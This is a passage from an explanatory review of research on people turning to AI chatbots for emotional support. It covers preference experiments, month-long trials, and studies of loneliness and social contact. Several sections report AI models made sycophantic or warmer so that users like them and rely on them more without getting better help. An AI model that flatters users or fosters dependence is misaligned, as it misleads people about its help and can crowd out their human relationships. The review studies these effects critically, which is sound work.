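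In all four studies, participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones, although a popular explanation is that human empathy means more because it takes effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains that a friend gives up time and energy to sit through a difficult conversation, while a chatbot gives up nothing. Effort did matter more when the writer was human. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with a full extra point of empathy for human replies and 0.59 points for AI ones. People may choose a human because they hope that person will try hard, and then read a reply that looks hurried.

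### Choosing AI for a conversation

Wenger and colleagues gave everyone the source they chose, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people like AI's replies in general or only when they have asked for them. Shi and colleagues separated these possibilities by letting people choose a partner and then assigning them one at random. They recruited 1,951 people for three studies and analyzed the choices of 1,894.

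Participants first recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month. They rated 14 statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, about what it would be like to share the experience with an AI and with a human stranger. The statements covered emotional support (such as feeling understood), freedom from judgement (such as being able to be honest about one's feelings), confidentiality, and advice. Participants also chose which partner they would prefer, before the ratings in the first study and after them in the other two.

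Overall, people expected more emotional support from the human than from AI (*d* = 0.43), but also more judgement (*d* = 0.71). In the first study, 75.5 percent of people chose AI, compared with 69.6 percent in the second and 63.2 percent in the third.

| Which partner people expected to be better | Everyone (1,894) | People who chose AI (1,279) | People who chose the human (615) |
|---|---|---|---|
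| Emotional support | Human by 0.79 | Human by 0.10 | Human by 2.24 |
| Freedom from judgement | AI by 1.32 | AI by 1.93 | No clear difference |
| Confidentiality | AI by 0.39 | AI by 1.04 | Human by 0.97 |
| Advice | No clear difference | AI by 0.63 | Human by 1.26 |

Most of the apparent rating–intention gap comes from combining two groups with different beliefs. On average, participants expected better support from a human, yet about two-thirds chose AI. But the third who chose the human account for more than 90 percent of the human advantage in expected support. Those who chose AI expected almost no difference in support (*d* = 0.06) but a very large difference in judgement (*d* = 1.17).

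Some people who chose AI still expected more support from the human, though. Among those who chose AI, the average difference in expected support was 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the differences follow a bell curve, about three in ten of these people expected at least one point more support from the human. That would be nearly a fifth of all participants. Avoiding judgement, keeping the matter private or getting better advice may have mattered more to them than the loss of support.

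In the first study, people might have adjusted their ratings to justify a choice they had already made, but the same pattern appeared in the other two studies, where they gave their ratings before choosing.

### How the conversations went

In the second and third studies, participants talked by text for five minutes with an AI or with another participant assigned to listen. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. The final analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience and excludes the listeners.

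Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it were more satisfied than those who got a human, by 1.22 points out of 7. They also rated their partner 0.72 points more empathic and their wish to continue the conversation 1.15 points higher. Among people who had chosen a human, AI and human conversations did not clearly differ in empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue.

Shi and colleagues conclude that AI support is better only when people have chosen it. This slightly overstates the result, because among people who wanted a human, those who got AI were 0.52 points more satisfied than those who got a human. The study was also less likely to detect small differences in this group, which had 328 people, compared with 616 who had chosen AI. Still, AI's advantage was clearly larger among those who had chosen it. Another AI model rated AI's messages in the transcripts as equally empathic whether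 or not the participant had wanted AI, so the difference probably lay in how people received the messages.

This casts some doubt on how far the ratings in the studies by Wenger and colleagues generalise, because only people who had just picked AI received AI replies. The same doubt applies to surveys of users, most of whom chose to open the chatbot. Their high ratings may be accurate for them but a poor guide to how someone who wanted a counsellor would feel if given a chatbot.

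The human listeners may have been easy to outperform, since their messages averaged 15 words, compared with 57 for the AI. Participants also wrote longer messages to the AI, averaging 29 words compared with 21 to the human listeners. They may have found it easier to confide in the AI, or people may simply write longer replies to longer messages.

### What people wanted next time

After the conversation, people who had talked with AI rated it 1.07 points more supportive than they had expected, and somewhat less judgmental. Those who had talked with a human found their partner much less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points, but no more supportive. Among people who had wanted a human and got one, ratings of support fell 0.69 points short of what they had expected.

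Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would prefer to talk to after their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked with AI, 70.1 percent chose AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked with a human. Because participants were randomly assigned to talk with AI or a human, the conversation itself probably caused most of this nearly 25-point difference.

Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that using AI for support makes people more likely to choose it again. Based on their counts, though, the human conversations seem to have accounted for more of the difference.

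| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | 2.4 points higher |
| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | 16.7 points lower |

Talking with AI hardly changed the overall share of people who preferred AI, but talking with a stranger lowered it considerably. The comparison is rough because the questions before and after the conversation differed. The first was about a conversation in the study, with "another participant" as the alternative to AI, and the second was about real life, with "a human stranger" as the alternative. A third group that answered both questions without talking to anyone would have shown how much the change in wording affected the answers.

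If the human conversations caused most of the change in preference, the most likely reason is that people found they had little to fear. Expected judgement was one of the two strongest predictors of whom people chose, and it changed most after they talked with a person. Some of the preference for AI may therefore come from a fear of judgement that talking with a kind stranger for five minutes can reduce. But people answered immediately after the conversation. The trial with OpenAI is a better test of whether preferences last, because Shi and colleagues asked again after 28 days.

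### Why the choices point in opposite directions

People chose the human about six times in ten in the studies by Wenger and colleagues, while only about a third of people did in those by Shi and colleagues. In both sets of studies, the human was a stranger and people knew which option was the human and which was the AI.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what people were choosing. Wenger and colleagues offered a single written reply with no further exchange, and in three of the studies the problem was imaginary, so people had little to be embarrassed about. Shi and colleagues offered a live conversation about a real experience, with a person who could go quiet or ask an awkward question. Fear of judgement, which many chatbot users also mention in surveys, should matter much more in that setting.

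This explanation is plausible, and the results rule out two others. When Wenger and colleagues asked about people's own lives, 58.4 percent still chose a human, so the use of imaginary problems can't be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues also didn't create the preference for AI by asking about judgement just before the choice, since AI was most popular in the study where the choice came first.

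The studies also differed in what they asked. Wenger and colleagues asked people whom they wanted an empathetic or compassionate response from, while Shi and colleagues asked whom they wanted to talk to. Someone might think of empathy as a human quality and still prefer to talk to a machine. Participants in the card studies could also switch between the human and AI decks from round to round, whereas Shi and colleagues asked for a single choice. Researchers could test whether fear of judgement explains the different results by offering some people a written note from either a stranger or an AI, and others a live chat with either one, keeping everything else the same. If it does, people should choose the AI much more often for the chat than for the note.

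People might choose differently if the human were a friend or a therapist. A friend knows the history and can still help next week, so people would probably expect more support from her than from a stranger. But a friend's bad opinion, unlike a stranger's, would still matter after the chat ended, so the woman might hesitate to tell her friend what she had shouted at her sister. A therapist also knows the client and sees her again, but has a duty of confidentiality and is used to hearing worse.

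## Month-long trials on liking, helpfulness and the wish to continue

People can form an opinion of a chatbot in five minutes, but they need longer to get bored with it or attached to it. Kirk and colleagues, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,026 British adults talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered the final questions a month later. Almost nine in ten people finished each study.

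The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British political issues. They also randomly varied how friendly the model was and whether it could draw on the person's earlier conversations. This access made little difference to most results.

### Making a model warmer or colder

A language model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it picks each word of its reply. Kirk and colleagues looked for one more list of numbers, called a steering vector, that would make the replies friendlier when they added it at one of these layers. They trained it on nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a formal one. The training adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the formal ones more likely. In use, the calculation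 is simple:

New numbers = original numbers + strength × steering vector

The researchers applied strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 to the model Llama-3.1-70B. At positive strengths it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed an interest in the user. They call these warmer versions relationship-seeking and the colder ones, with negative strengths, relationship-avoiding.

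Telling the model to be friendly would have been easier, but participants could have undone the instruction by asking it to be more businesslike. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that were following instructions lost about 4 points on a 10-point scale of friendliness, while steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point.

Increasing the vector's strength made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier, meaning it was more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of strengths, but people may still have liked the warmer versions partly because those versions agreed with them more.

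### Likeable but no more helpful

Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after every conversation. Each week they also reported how much they relied on it, how well they felt it understood them and how sad they felt when conversations ended. At the end of the month they said how likely they were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in future.

| Average difference, in points out of 100 | Warmer models compared with colder ones | Emotional conversations compared with political ones |
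|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Engaging | +5.4 | +0.6, not significant |
| Helpful | +0.2, not significant | −4.3 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 | +1.9, not significant |
| Likely to seek AI company or support | +5.8 | +7.4 |

People who talked to warmer AI models liked them more and wanted AI companionship more afterwards, but found them no more helpful. This fits the technology acceptance model, in which people's feelings about a program can affect their intention to use it separately from how useful they find it. But a survey about usefulness alone would have missed the reason these people's intentions changed.

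The results for emotional conversations are closer to the rating–intention gap. People who had emotional conversations rated the model less helpful than people who discussed politics did, but they relied on it more and were more likely to expect to seek AI support. The difference in helpfulness ratings grew by 0.28 points per session. If it grew steadily, it went from about 2 points at the first session to about 7 at the twentieth. Over the same month, the difference in reliance grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points.

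Part of the difference in reliance comes from the questions, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and acting on its advice. People discussing politics get little advice to act on. That doesn't explain why the difference grew, but a fall in reliance among those people could.

Another possible reason for the fall in helpfulness is that participants had to find something personal to talk about every weekday, whether or not anything was wrong. The woman who quarrelled with her sister opened ChatGPT because she was upset, and might have found it much less helpful on an uneventful day.

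Only a third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, so the plans most of them reported were plans to start. Those who spent a month discussing personal matters with a model had already tried something like it, unlike those who discussed politics, and familiarity alone could account for some of the 7.4-point difference between the groups.

### How far liking fell

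After the first session, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk by 62 percent, to 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change came from rising ratings of the colder models, which gained nearly 4 points over the month. Ratings of the warmer models fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in total.

The average drop of 3 points out of 100 is small, and after a month people still found the warmer models more engaging. So if people came to want these models more over time, they mostly still liked them too.

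### Sadness, goodbyes and plans

Sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer models, while people's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people came to want a kind of social contact that the AI did not provide.

They also tested attachment by watching what people did. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could then say goodbye to their model or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time but earned them nothing more. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and these people had reported much more sadness than the rest (66 points compared with 36).

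In the single-session study, 28 percent of people said goodbye, so politeness or curiosity may explain much of this behaviour. The share was about 1.6 times as large after a month. Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye by then, but that figure is a ratio of odds. They also didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

Overall, people were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to warmer models than to colder ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16 percent felt worse about the model afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. The researchers suspect that people said goodbye to the coldest version to see how such a formal system would handle a social ritual.

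The effect on people's plans is harder to explain by politeness. It also seems to require repeated use, because after a single session neither the model's warmth nor the topic clearly affected how likely people were to seek companionship from AI a month later.

### Testing the wanting account

If people can come to want a chatbot more than they like it, wanting and liking should change differently over time. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by sadness at the end of conversations, and liking by likeability and engagement. They then estimated whether each measure rose or fell for each person.

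| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 13% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 19% |

The researchers say the 23 percent whose liking fell while their sadness rose showed signs of dependency. But they counted only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by half a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the model.

Sadness rose for 68 percent of people and liking fell for 42 percent. If the two changes were unrelated, about 29 percent of people (0.68 × 0.42) would have shown both, but only 23 percent did. Liking and sadness therefore tended to rise or fall together, as one would expect if people are sorry to lose things they enjoy.

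Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence for the wanting account. The dependency pattern was about 8 percentage points more common among people who discussed emotional matters with a warmer model than among those who discussed politics with a colder one. Because people were assigned at random, the conversations probably caused the difference.

However, part of the difference arises because people grew to like the colder models more over time, and anyone who did could not be counted among those whose liking fell.

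Warmth also increased both liking and the desire for AI company, but it did not make the AI more helpful. Liking and desire were highest at a warmth strength of 0.5 and fell when replies were warmer than that. By the researchers' scoring, a typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as theirs at 0.27.

### Other explanations

Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, which suggests that they may have been sad partly because a routine was ending. People can feel this way even about a routine that has begun to bore them. However, participants had the same schedule whichever model they talked to, so the end of the routine can explain the general rise in sadness but not the extra sadness among people with warmer models.

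Participants were paid and may have kept coming for the money, so their attendance is a poor measure of whether they wanted to continue. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that unpaid users might not stay with the colder models long enough to grow fond of them. Payment is less likely to explain participants' plans to seek AI company after the study, when nobody would be paying them.

The role of habit is harder to judge. Talking to a model every weekday for a month could make opening it automatic, but questions about sadness and future plans don't measure whether it did. A habit is also usually tied to a particular app or time of day, whereas the final question was about seeking company or support from AI in general.

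If habit keeps people using a chatbot, a long break should weaken that habit. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than 30 assistants. Two weeks after the study period, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time using AI than the one-day group.

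However, 326 people also shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no clear difference in messages or time spent. The effect may have been too small to detect among so few people, or participants may have overestimated how much they had cut down. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and similar tasks, and would have needed it again as soon as the ban ended. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a break would weaken a habit of confiding in a chatbot.

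In the British trial, participants who were lonelier and had weaker social ties at the start found the model less engaging, by 2.9 points for each standard deviation, but were more likely to plan to seek AI company, by 3.2 points. This result fits an explanation based on poor access to human company better than one based on habit or wanting. Interdependence theory predicts this combination because isolated people have fewer alternatives to the chatbot, however little they enjoy it. But lonely people may also want more company of every kind, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign loneliness.

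The trial doesn't show addiction in the clinical sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, who led the review, concluded that the studies had established neither true attachment nor behavioural addiction.

Dolan describes attachment as wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, feeling secure enough with them to explore the world, and being upset by separation. Problematic use means losing control, neglecting other parts of life or continuing despite harm. Sadness when a conversation ends is a sign of attachment, but it isn't evidence of problematic use.

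### Relief without lasting benefit

Using a warmer model for four weeks had no clear effect on people's emotional or social health compared with using colder models. Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by −0.02 standard deviations. Social health, which combined loneliness and social ties, differed by 0.05 standard deviations.

People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. But they were about as well as people who had discussed emotional matters only once, while people who discussed politics all month did better than those who had discussed it once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have spent on something more useful. This interpretation depends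 on comparing two studies whose participants might have differed in other ways.

The warmer models improved people's mood more during the conversation, by 2.9 points, though this benefit shrank over the month. Short-lived relief gives people a sensible reason to return to a chatbot even if it doesn't improve their lives overall. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, makes a similar point in an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, calling a chatbot a "digital painkiller".

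### Students who could stop when they liked

Li's comparison comes from a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned them to text another first-year student every day, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence about their day. Sam listened, asked follow-up questions and remembered earlier conversations. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students who texted Sam or another student exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day.

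Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9 percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

404 Media suggests on this basis that lonely young people are probably better off texting a stranger. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because most of these students were not very lonely to begin with. The pairs had also met briefly in person before texting, which may have helped them get on.

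Sam reduced loneliness no more than the one-sentence diary did, but students were in a less negative mood after texting Sam than after writing the diary. Sam also showed more empathy than the human partners. But students showed more empathy towards another student than towards Sam, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it.

After the two weeks, the researchers told students that their chat rooms would stay open for another week. Li told Hepburn that 14 percent of the chatbot group continued, compared with 33 percent of the human pairs and 3 percent of the diary writers. About a third of the students with human partners also exchanged contact details.

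These figures are compatible with the British trial, in which emotional conversations and warmer models raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI company by 6 or 7 points out of 100. That increase could mean that only a few more people would return. The British researchers asked people about their plans, whereas the Canadian researchers observed what students did without pay or instructions.

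### Why few students went back to Sam

Most students in every group stopped, including two-thirds of the human pairs, partly because the assignment had ended. The human pairs had an advantage because either student could restart the conversation. If each student had an 18 percent chance of writing first and the partner always replied, 1 − 0.82², or 33 percent, of pairs would continue. So if Sam only answered messages, students might have been only slightly keener to text each other than Sam.

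Researchers assigned the students to Sam, and in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, AI had a larger advantage among people who had wanted it. Everyday users are therefore probably more likely than these students to return to a chatbot.

The students' alternatives to Sam probably mattered too. A new student lives and studies among people who are also looking for friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Students who had come to like confiding in a chatbot could also have switched to ChatGPT, and they would not have been counted among those who returned to Sam.

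A week is also a short time to wait for a student to need comfort. If every student in the chatbot group had one bad night a month and intended to go back to Sam only then, about a quarter of them would have done so before the chat rooms closed.

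## Whether chatbot use changes how people turn to one another

People who can't easily reach a friend or therapist may use a chatbot instead, which may then make them less inclined to look for human support. The woman who wrote to ChatGPT after quarrelling with her sister might not mention the quarrel to her friend. Her friend would then know less about her life and be a little harder to confide in next time. But the chatbot's reply could also have helped her work out what to say, so that she rang her sister.

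In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) described two ways AI might affect relationships before they ran a large trial in France. It might complement human contact by helping people cope, which would strengthen their relationships, or it might be such a convenient substitute that people would make less effort to see each other. They did not predict which effect would be stronger.

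### A month of talking to ChatGPT

A preference shift is a change in whom a person would choose to talk to, caused by earlier use of one source. Shi and colleagues looked for one in a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick both a chatbot and a human, or say they had no preference.

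| Topic of daily conversations | Chose a chatbot: start | Chose a chatbot: end | Chose a human: start | Chose a human: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Most people still chose a human at the end, even in the group that had spent a month discussing personal topics. In that group, the final shares for chatbots and humans add up to 115.5 percent, so at least 15.5 percent ticked both. Some of those who stopped ticking a human may also have moved to "no preference" rather than to the chatbot.

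People who discussed non-personal matters used ChatGPT just as regularly, but their preferences hardly changed, so familiarity with the program can't explain the shift. The personal group's preference for a chatbot rose by about 13 percentage points more than theirs, and its preference for a human fell by about 9 points more. In the open-ended group, preference for a chatbot clearly rose, but there was no clear fall in preference for a human.

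The open-ended group's chatbot use was the closest to everyday use. Software classed only 9.6 percent of this group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1 percent in the personal group, yet preference for a chatbot rose nearly as much (9.5 points compared with 11.6). A few emotional conversations may therefore be enough to increase someone's preference for a chatbot, especially if that person chooses when to have them.

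However, 31.6 percent of the personal group and 20.2 percent of the non-personal group chose a chatbot at the start, a difference that would rarely arise by chance in groups of about 330. Dropout may explain this difference, since fewer than half of those who enrolled were in the final analysis. People who disliked confiding in AI had more reason to leave if the researchers had told them to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, but the people who left might have been the least likely to change their minds, so the shift could be smaller among people in general.

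The researchers also asked the final question while the daily conversations were still recent. The trial therefore shows that a preference can build up over a month, but not that it lasts once the conversations stop. The researchers did not record whom participants actually confided in.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that, in the same trial, neither the topic nor whether people typed or spoke had a significant effect on wellbeing. So the group whose preferences moved furthest towards AI did not end up clearly lonelier than the others. People who chose to use ChatGPT for more than the required five minutes did fare worse, but they were not randomly assigned to use it longer, and they may have done so because they were already lonely.

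### Flattery and the effort of being understood

A chatbot that agrees with everything may make talking to friends seem like hard work. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this in five studies with 3,075 American adults (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026). They told one version of GPT-4o to agree with people and support their views. A neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and in two of the studies a third version challenged what people said. Effect sizes in brackets are Cohen's *d*.

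| Study | People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they would want from either someone close or an AI | Wanted more emotional support (0.77) and recognition of their strengths (0.64) from someone close; no clear difference for practical advice |
| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal problem with the flattering or neutral AI | Flattering AI gave more emotional support (0.54) and recognition (0.73); no clear difference for practical advice |
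| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then imagined raising the problem with a friend, relative or partner | After flattery, expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (0.26) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of the three versions, or none | With flattery, were less satisfied with their social interactions than with neutral AI (0.20) |
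| 5 | 500 | Tried all three versions without labels | 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one |

The two effects in the paper's title come from different studies. People expected the extra effort after one conversation, but nobody checked whether talking to the friend really was harder. Feeling that one has talked about a problem enough could also be good, if the problem no longer needs discussing. The lower satisfaction came from the three-week study, but the difference was small (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

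People who talked to the flattering AI did not spend less time with others (*d* of −0.03) or feel clearly less understood by them (−0.08). But they felt only 0.13 points less understood by the AI than by other people, compared with 0.56 points less for those who talked to the neutral version. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 41 percent of the fall in satisfaction.

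Interdependence theory suggests a possible explanation, which is that an AI that always seems to understand could raise people's expectations and make the same friends less satisfying. The 41 percent estimate is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups because the researchers did not randomly vary the size of the gap.

People's inclination to seek advice also shifted. They still preferred close friends and family to the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. The effect was no larger among people with weak social ties, so having many friends did not seem to protect against it.

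These results compare two kinds of AI and provide little evidence about using AI compared with not using it. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, whereas the researchers measured satisfaction with social interactions every week. The researchers also chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Ordinary chatbots probably fall between the two versions. The researchers had to run each of the neutral version's replies through the model a second time to remove the approval that the model tends to add by default.

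In the last study, people who preferred the flattering AI mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Like the warmer models in the British trial, the flattering AI was more appealing but didn't seem to give better help.

### Two weeks without AI

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks than among those who gave them up for a day. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile.

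The two-week group also reported more frequent contact with people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and slightly more social support (0.10). In short daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people, and the difference grew over time. Their working hours, mood and general wellbeing did not clearly change. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again.

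But the experiment does not isolate emotional support. When asked how often they used AI for various purposes, 84.4 percent of participants gave productivity their highest rating. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people miss small chances for contact when they ask AI practical questions. During the ban, some participants asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. In written answers, 7.7 percent of the two-week group described turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, and 9.2 percent mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they used their devices less. A ban on any popular app might have that second effect. About as many people reported little or no change in their social lives (42.3 percent)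 as reported an improvement (41.5 percent).

This could still affect emotional support indirectly. People often confide in someone they already talk to about ordinary things, so a woman who no longer asks her colleague for help with a report may have one fewer person to tell about a quarrel. The experiment was too short to show whether that happens.

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. Those who had given it up may have tried harder to see people, or been more likely to notice when they did. More of the two-week group finished the study, 86 percent compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, perhaps because they could earn a bonus of $80 and the others less than $6. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the uneven dropout.

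### Personal conversations every day

The French trial comes closer to emotional support. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The rest carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often.

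*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, among 12,365 participants, those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant but also spent less time in person with friends and family. A survey about only the conversations would have made them look like a success.

The trial is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but even a tiny effect could show up clearly. Fréget and colleagues planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which is smaller than the fall in loneliness when Americans gave up AI.

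It is also unclear how much AI itself was responsible. Anyone who sets aside time each day to think about personal concerns may dwell on them, with or without a chatbot. The economists had anticipated this. One of them, Louis Fréget, told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might prolong rumination or reinforce a grievance and make someone less inclined to go out. A third group that wrote about their concerns in a diary would have helped separate the effect of AI from that of dwelling on problems. The researchers also did not see the conversations and relied on participants to report how often they had them.

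The British trial by Kirk and colleagues was more reassuring, since people's well-being was about the same after a month of emotional conversations as after just one conversation. The French result deserves more weight on this point because it comes from randomly assigned groups in a single trial. But only the French participants chose their own chatbots, and either trial could be a poor guide to how chatbots affect people who use them only when upset.

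The French and American experiments agree on one finding, that people saw others less when they added personal conversations with AI and more when they gave up AI. Neither shows that people who needed comfort failed to get it from a friend, because the researchers counted meals and meetings but did not record what people talked about.

### Which comes first over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered all four surveys. In each survey, between 26 and 30 percent had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months, including seeking company and asking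 for advice on life decisions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. People whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. A feedback loop between isolation and chatbot use would produce this pattern.

Folk and Dunn found that greater chatbot use led to more loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader measure of social connection. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using them more did not clearly make people feel less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that this measure reflects a more stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is reasonable, but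 the evidence for harm still comes from one question.

Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but they can't rule out a third factor that causes both. Someone whose best friend is drifting away might start using a chatbot in March and feel more isolated in July, though they would have felt just as isolated without it. The researchers asked about major events such as moving house or breaking up, and these did not predict greater chatbot use, but a fading friendship isn't that kind of event. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

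*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared how the language of people who used AI companions changed with how it changed among similar people who did not. The users came to express more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts, though they also wrote more about other people. The researchers could match the two groups only on what they had recorded, so the comparison may miss whatever led someone to try a companion app at that moment.

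Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other, but this feedback would matter little if both effects were weak. In an invented example, each extra point of loneliness adds 0.1 points of chatbot use, and each extra point of use adds 0.1 points of loneliness. If a bad month makes someone 1 point lonelier, the chatbot would add only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 points in the first round and almost nothing after that. If both effects were 0.5, it would add 0.25 points in the first round and about a third of a point in total. The effects in the experiments, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations over a few weeks, suggest that most people are closer to the first case. Small changes could still build up over years, or be much larger for a few people.

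### Evidence that chatbots can support human contact

Some research finds no harm, or a benefit. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Social network size and a tendency towards negative emotions were among the factors that mattered more. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Osmonbekov describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but the programme had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to the chatbot.

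A person may feel better after talking to a chatbot in the evening, but lonelier by the end of the month because she spent those evenings at home. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and has nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. On this view, the same chatbot could help an isolated widower and slightly harm a student with friends nearby. Dunn also says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

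Chatbots can also help people prepare to talk to each other, as some users say in interviews. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. They did not rate it any differently, so there was no sign that rehearsing with a supportive chatbot made the real person disappointing.

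This is the clearest evidence that a chatbot can lead someone towards another person. It seems to conflict with the finding that flattery makes people expect more effort from a friend, but the tasks were different. One group used AI to plan a conversation they already knew they needed to have, and the other used it to talk over a problem they might otherwise have taken to a friend. The woman could use ChatGPT either way, by asking how to begin a call to her sister or by asking whether her sister was being unfair in the quarrel.

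Many people also use chatbots alongside professional care. About seven in ten respondents in the American survey of people with recent mental health problems were in therapy, on medication or both. This shows that people can use chatbots heavily without giving up on professional help. The chatbot may still take something away from that care, since someone may tell it things she would otherwise have told her therapist.

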